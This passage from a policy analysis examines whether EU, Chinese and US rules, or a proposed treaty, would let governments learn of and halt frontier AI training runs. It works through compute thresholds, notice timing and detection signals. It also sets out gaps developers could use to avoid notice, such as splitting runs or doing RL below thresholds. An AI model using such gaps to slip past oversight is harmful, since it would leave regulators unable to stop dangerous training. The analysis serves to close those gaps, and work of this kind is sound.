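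If the company never releases the model but its staff in California and Dublin use it, the Commission would probably have to show that a product depends on the model or that its use affects the rights of people in the EU. If it succeeded, it could try to end the use in Dublin, but it would have less basis for ending the use in California, because its powers concern the European market. The American export order against Anthropic had a similar weakness, since it would have let American staff keep using the models.

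The Commission normally can't regulate a model that a company trains and uses entirely outside the EU and never offers there. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if researchers in California used the model to design a training method and colleagues in Paris adopted the method, because people in the EU would then be using the model's output. On this reading, colleagues sharing work could be enough to bring a model under the Act, and it's unclear how the Commission would then halt the model in California.

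Selling the model to another company outside the EU could also bring it under the Act. If the buyer builds the model into a product for Europe, the Commission considers the original developer responsible for the model unless the developer has clearly ruled out such use, in which case the buyer takes on the duties.

European law probably did not apply to the July model either. OpenAI has not reported that any of the few researchers who used it worked in Europe.

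### China's rules for generative AI

China's 2023 rules exempt even more pre-release work. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in AGORA's translation, excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. The exemption expressly includes use, so a company can let its staff work with an unreleased model without coming under these rules. European law is much less clear on whether such internal use is exempt.

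The regulators chose this limit deliberately. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that an earlier draft covered anyone who developed and used generative AI products to serve the public. The final version dropped the reference to development and added the exemption. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* links the change to the regulators' wish to support the technology.

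Once a company offers a public service, the rules also apply to how it trained the model. For example, it must have used lawful sources of data. Officials can order the company to suspend the service, but the rules give them no such power over a model that has not reached the public.

In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that people could lose control of AI. The framework is guidance, so it gives officials no new power to halt a model.

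### China's ethics reviews

China's trial rules on the ethics of AI research cover work done before release. Ten government departments issued them in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The rules apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, including risks to life, health or public order. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation that describes the ethics review process.

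Every company or university doing such research must have an ethics committee, or use an outside review centre if its own committee can't do the job. The project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, the data, the tests and the response to emergencies. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.

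Reviewers can later suspend or terminate an approved project if the risks change, and nothing in the text suggests that this power excludes training runs. But many of these reviewers will sit on the developer's own committee. The rules require companies to make sure the committee can work independently, though it may still find it hard to stop its employer's most important project.

Some projects also need approval from a panel of experts organised by the government. These include projects to develop models that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems for situations that involve safety risks. A general-purpose language model could plausibly fall into the first category, and some AI agents into the second. A project can skip this review if it already needs official registration or approval that covers ethics. Registration mainly applies to public services, so expert review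 may matter more for models that a company does not release.

The review schedule is poorly suited to fast-moving incidents. Reviewers check most approved projects at least once a year and those on the list at least every six months, so a three-month training run could begin and end between checks. The person in charge must promptly report any change in risk, but the rules set no deadline for the committee to act. An emergency procedure normally takes up to 72 hours, but it is for reviewing urgent projects during events such as public emergencies.

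The reviewers may also see danger differently from AI safety researchers. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an earlier draft translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as protecting human life and the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could therefore halt a model for political reasons, or approve one that is politically harmless but good at hacking.

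It's too early to know how strictly committees will use these powers. The government started a pilot programme only in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review*.

### Who needs the exemptions?

The table compares what European and Chinese reviewers could do about the same three models.

| Model | European Union | China |
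|---|---|---|
| In training for later sale | The Commission can restrict the sale, but has no clear power to stop a new run | The ethics reviewers can suspend or end the project |
| Used only by the developer's staff | The Commission may be able to act if a product depends on the model | The ethics reviewers can act if the use is part of research they oversee |
| Trained abroad and never offered locally | Usually outside the Act | Outside both the 2023 and the 2026 rules |

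China's reviewers can act earlier than the European Commission, but they often belong to the organisation they would have to stop. The Commission is independent of the developer, but its clearest powers start when a model reaches the market. A law that combined early review with independence would let an outside body halt a dangerous run before release. It would also remove some of the protection that the exemptions give researchers.

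Universities have the strongest claim to that protection. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour in models sometimes have to create it on purpose, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety for every model could prevent this work. Officials could also use their power over research to suppress projects they dislike.

The European exemption may protect universities less than it seems to. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary scientific publishing can bring a researcher's work under the Act. A scientist who shares a model openly could therefore lose the exemption, while a company that keeps its model private would still have it.

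Reviews would also burden small laboratories more than large developers. If a laboratory had to wait the full 30 days before each of four projects in a year, it could lose nearly four months. China reduces this burden with a simpler procedure for low-risk projects and minor changes.

A compute threshold could protect most small laboratories without exempting the largest runs. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. It first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because the smaller models it had looked at came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher, so very few universities would reach it.

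Lawmakers could therefore keep both exemptions for smaller models and let the Commission halt development above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's threshold applies to all the computation used to train a model, so a small amount of RL on a very large base model would still be covered. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs might fall below the threshold, and the Commission would need to designate such models individually, as it already can for models it considers as capable as those above the threshold.

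## Would a government learn of a training run in time to halt it?

A government can halt a training run only if it learns of the run before it ends. European rules might provide that notice if the developer plans to sell the model there. The United States has no comparable federal rule in force, so its officials mostly depend on what developers volunteer.

A useful notice could fit on one page. It would state:

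- who the developer is and where the machines are
- when the run will start and how long it should last
- how much computation the developer plans to use
- which model the run starts from, if it doesn't start from scratch
- how the developer will isolate and monitor the model and protect its weights
- whom to call, at any hour, to stop the run.

The starting model matters because a short RL run on a very capable model may be more dangerous than a long pretraining run. The contact matters most in an emergency, because OpenAI expects its own staff to decide on a pause within 30 minutes and an official could easily spend longer than that finding the right person. The developer would also have to correct the notice when its plans change. Anthropic, for example, moved a run from November to January.

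### What governments have asked for

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports on the training of powerful models. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

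Under the rule, a company would email Commerce each quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months. Commerce would reply with questions about the run's security, who held the weights and the model's safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable run, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report, so Commerce would notice if it stopped reporting. But the rule did not expressly ask for a start date, a starting model or an emergency contact.

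The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA, and the order behind it ended in January 2025 (Voxlogue). The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. A later president could probably use that power again while the law remains in force.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Most of a model's training is over by then. A developer may also ask for an assessment while a model is still under development, but is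 not required to.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These evaluations too take place before release, but they may come long after training began.

Of these schemes, only the EU's is both binding and in force. *Article 52* of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should in particular give the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and explain the estimate. The guidelines do not list the site, the start date or a person who can stop the run. The Commission's *General FAQ* applies the duty to models that a company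 will place on the EU market.

Some newer proposals would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers give the National Security Agency information about training. Amodei's proposals from the same month would let regulators block a frontier run before it starts, which they could do only if developers told them about it. In China, project leaders must already submit a research plan for ethics review, but often only to their own employer's committee.

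### How quickly a run passes a threshold

The European Commission suggests a simple way to estimate training computation:

computation = processors × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that processors achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 processors, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

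That peak speed is close to the 989 trillion operations a second that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives for NVIDIA's H100. This MIRI paper contains a draft treaty with much lower thresholds than any existing law. The table shows how long the example cluster would take to reach each threshold.

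| Threshold | Where it applies | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Advance reports under MIRI's draft treaty | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs under the draft treaty | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on larger training runs under the draft treaty | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports under the 2024 Commerce proposal | 29 days |

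If a European notice were due only after the model crossed the threshold, the developer could wait until day 17 to send it. In the two weeks after the crossing, the cluster would have added nearly five times the threshold, for a total of about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission then gave the developer the usual ten working days to respond, the run would be a month old and past 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone issued an order.

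A late notice would still have some value. On day 17, more than 80% of a 90-day run would remain. But a two-week run would already be over, and the developer would have a finished model.

A government therefore has to learn of a run from the developer's plans. This is practical because a developer has to reserve chips and money for a large run well before it starts. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate their total computation before the main pretraining run and to notify it if the estimate exceeds the threshold. It accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore end up using 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so the Commission tells developers with estimates below the threshold to keep checking.

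Even with this rule, the Commission may learn of a run too late. The two weeks start when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, regardless of when training begins. A developer that settled its plan a week before training might send the notice a week into the run, when it had already used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act also requires notice "without delay", which should shorten the wait, but it doesn't set a minimum notice period before training begins.

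Quarterly reports have a similar weakness. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May could pass 10²⁶ operations by 30 May, but its next report would not be due until 15 July. Few companies would plan a run that large in two weeks, but one that already had a cluster might reassign the cluster from another project. A duty to notify at least 30 days before the start, with a faster procedure for urgent changes, would deal with both problems.

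### Training that needs no notice

A threshold for large runs misses much of the training that now makes models more capable. The table compares how four cases would fare.

| Case | Commerce proposal | Article 52 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on an existing model | Notice only if the RL run exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Apparently no second notice for the same model | Report above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²³ |
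| Several smaller runs | No notice if each stays below the line | Counted together if they feed one model | Report for each run above 10²² FLOP |
| A model distilled from a larger one | Only the new model's run counts | The larger model's training doesn't count | Report if the new run exceeds 10²² FLOP |
| A model for staff only | Same as any other | Usually no notice | Same as any other |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the largest gap. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one pretraining run as the same model, so one notice seems to cover it permanently. Officials would know the model existed but might not know that its developer had just begun training it to hack. The Commerce proposal defined training to include RL. But when developers used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, a model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would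 have had an RL run of only 2 × 10²⁴.

In Europe, a company can do even more training without notice if another company developed the model. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If an open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP of RL and stay below that limit.

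A developer could avoid reporting more easily by splitting a run under the Commerce proposal than under the EU's rules. Five separate runs of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would each occupy the example cluster for 26 days, and the Commerce proposal would not require a report on any of them. The European Commission adds up all the computation that contributes to a model, including the training of any weights the developer merges into it. It excludes experiments that contribute to the model only through what researchers learn from them.

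The Commission also holds that a developer distilling a larger model into a smaller one must count the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded examples, but not the computation that trained the larger model. Suppose the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, generating the data takes 10²⁴, and training the smaller model takes 4 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is then 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold. The Commission should already know about the larger model if the developer plans to sell it in Europe. If the developer keeps the larger model for its own staff, the Commission may not learn of either model.

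Neither Article 52 nor the Commerce proposal would clearly have covered the RL used to train OpenAI's July model, which the company never meant to release. To cover such cases, a rule would need either a lower threshold for post-training or a duty to report any new RL run on a model already above the main threshold.

### Could officials find a run that nobody reported?

Chip purchases give the earliest warning, because a frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment on the Commerce proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, recommended a registry of large collections of chips. Such a registry can't show what the chips are doing, but it can rule out companies with too few chips for a frontier run. At the speeds in the example, a company with 20,000 chips would need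 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Commerce proposal would also have required reports of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. Scher and colleagues put the peak for 100,000 H100s at 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just below that threshold. The owner might still have had to report them, because the proposal did not specify a numerical precision and chips can do more operations a second with less precise numbers.

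Electricity use is harder to interpret. The local utility will notice a cluster that draws 200 megawatts, but a data centre that switches from serving customers to training may draw much the same power. The regular power swings of a large training job could reveal it, but the batteries and filler programs that protect the grid from those swings would also hide them. Power readings also reveal a run only after it has begun.

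Cloud providers know who has rented their chips, how many and for how long. A law could require them to report the largest contracts before the customer starts using the chips. Providers can't necessarily see what the customer runs, though, and a developer that owns its data centres has no provider to report it. Such reports would be most useful for finding companies that regulators had not heard of.

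Staff could reveal much more than any meter. An employee may know when a run will start, which model it will start from and which safeguards the company has skipped. Chaudhry also asked for a confidential channel through which workers could report this. The channel would be cheap to run, but a government can't rely on it, because it works only if someone takes a personal risk and does so in time.

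These signals work better as a check on notices than as a replacement for them. If a company has just filled a new data centre with chips but reported no large run, officials know to question it. European law already makes some use of this idea, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk if it learns that the developer failed to report it.

### Declared runs under a treaty

Some proposals would require developers to get permission for a training run, not just give notice of it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft of November 2025 sets out the procedure in much more detail.

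Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a country would have to give that body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe.

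To make secret runs difficult, countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. They would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips where possible, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, an estimate that assumes the chips run at nearly full speed. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

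A declared cluster could break the rules much faster. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of a suitable airport. In 12 hours the example cluster would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well past the limit for a whole run. Visiting inspectors would arrive too late, so the treaty would need people or tamper-resistant monitors at the site all the time. Scher and colleagues plan for continuous physical access at first, and hope that monitoring built into the chips will later reduce the need for it.

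They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and they call their numbers best guesses. The 10²⁴ limit is less compute than DeepSeek used to train V3, so the treaty would stop frontier training altogether. A government that only wants time to examine risky runs could adopt the advance reports and pause orders without the ban.

### Secrecy, false alarms and paperwork

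Developers have reason to worry about what a notice reveals. A rival could use the date and size of a run to estimate when to expect the next model, and a thief could use the address of the cluster. Commerce promised to treat developers' reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. In Europe, developers must file through a secure system called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

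Confidentiality rules don't stop hackers, so asking companies for little information is the better protection. A one-page notice contains no code, weights or training data, and officials could store the site address separately. The objection applies much more strongly to MIRI's draft, which would let inspectors from a rival country see a company's code and data. To limit the danger, the draft would log access and forbid inspectors to take data away. Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

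False alarms are less of a problem if officials treat a notice as a reason to ask questions, not as grounds for a halt. Developers will sometimes report runs they later postpone, and a jump in power use may turn out to be ordinary customer traffic. A phone call can settle most of these cases. Receiving so many notices that nobody reads them would be worse, and this could happen as chips improve and more companies cross a fixed threshold. The European Commission says its 10²⁵ threshold is under review. Raising it would reduce the number of notices, but better training methods make models below any given threshold more capable each year.

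The paperwork would cost very little. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year, roughly a fifth of the cost of leaving the example cluster idle for a day at the lowest price. A waiting period could cost much more if it left chips unused, but a developer could usually file while still preparing the data and machines.

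A developer that had reported a planned training run could start it on the planned date unless officials had a separate legal power to stop it. Some companies may still fear that a duty to report will grow into a duty to ask permission.
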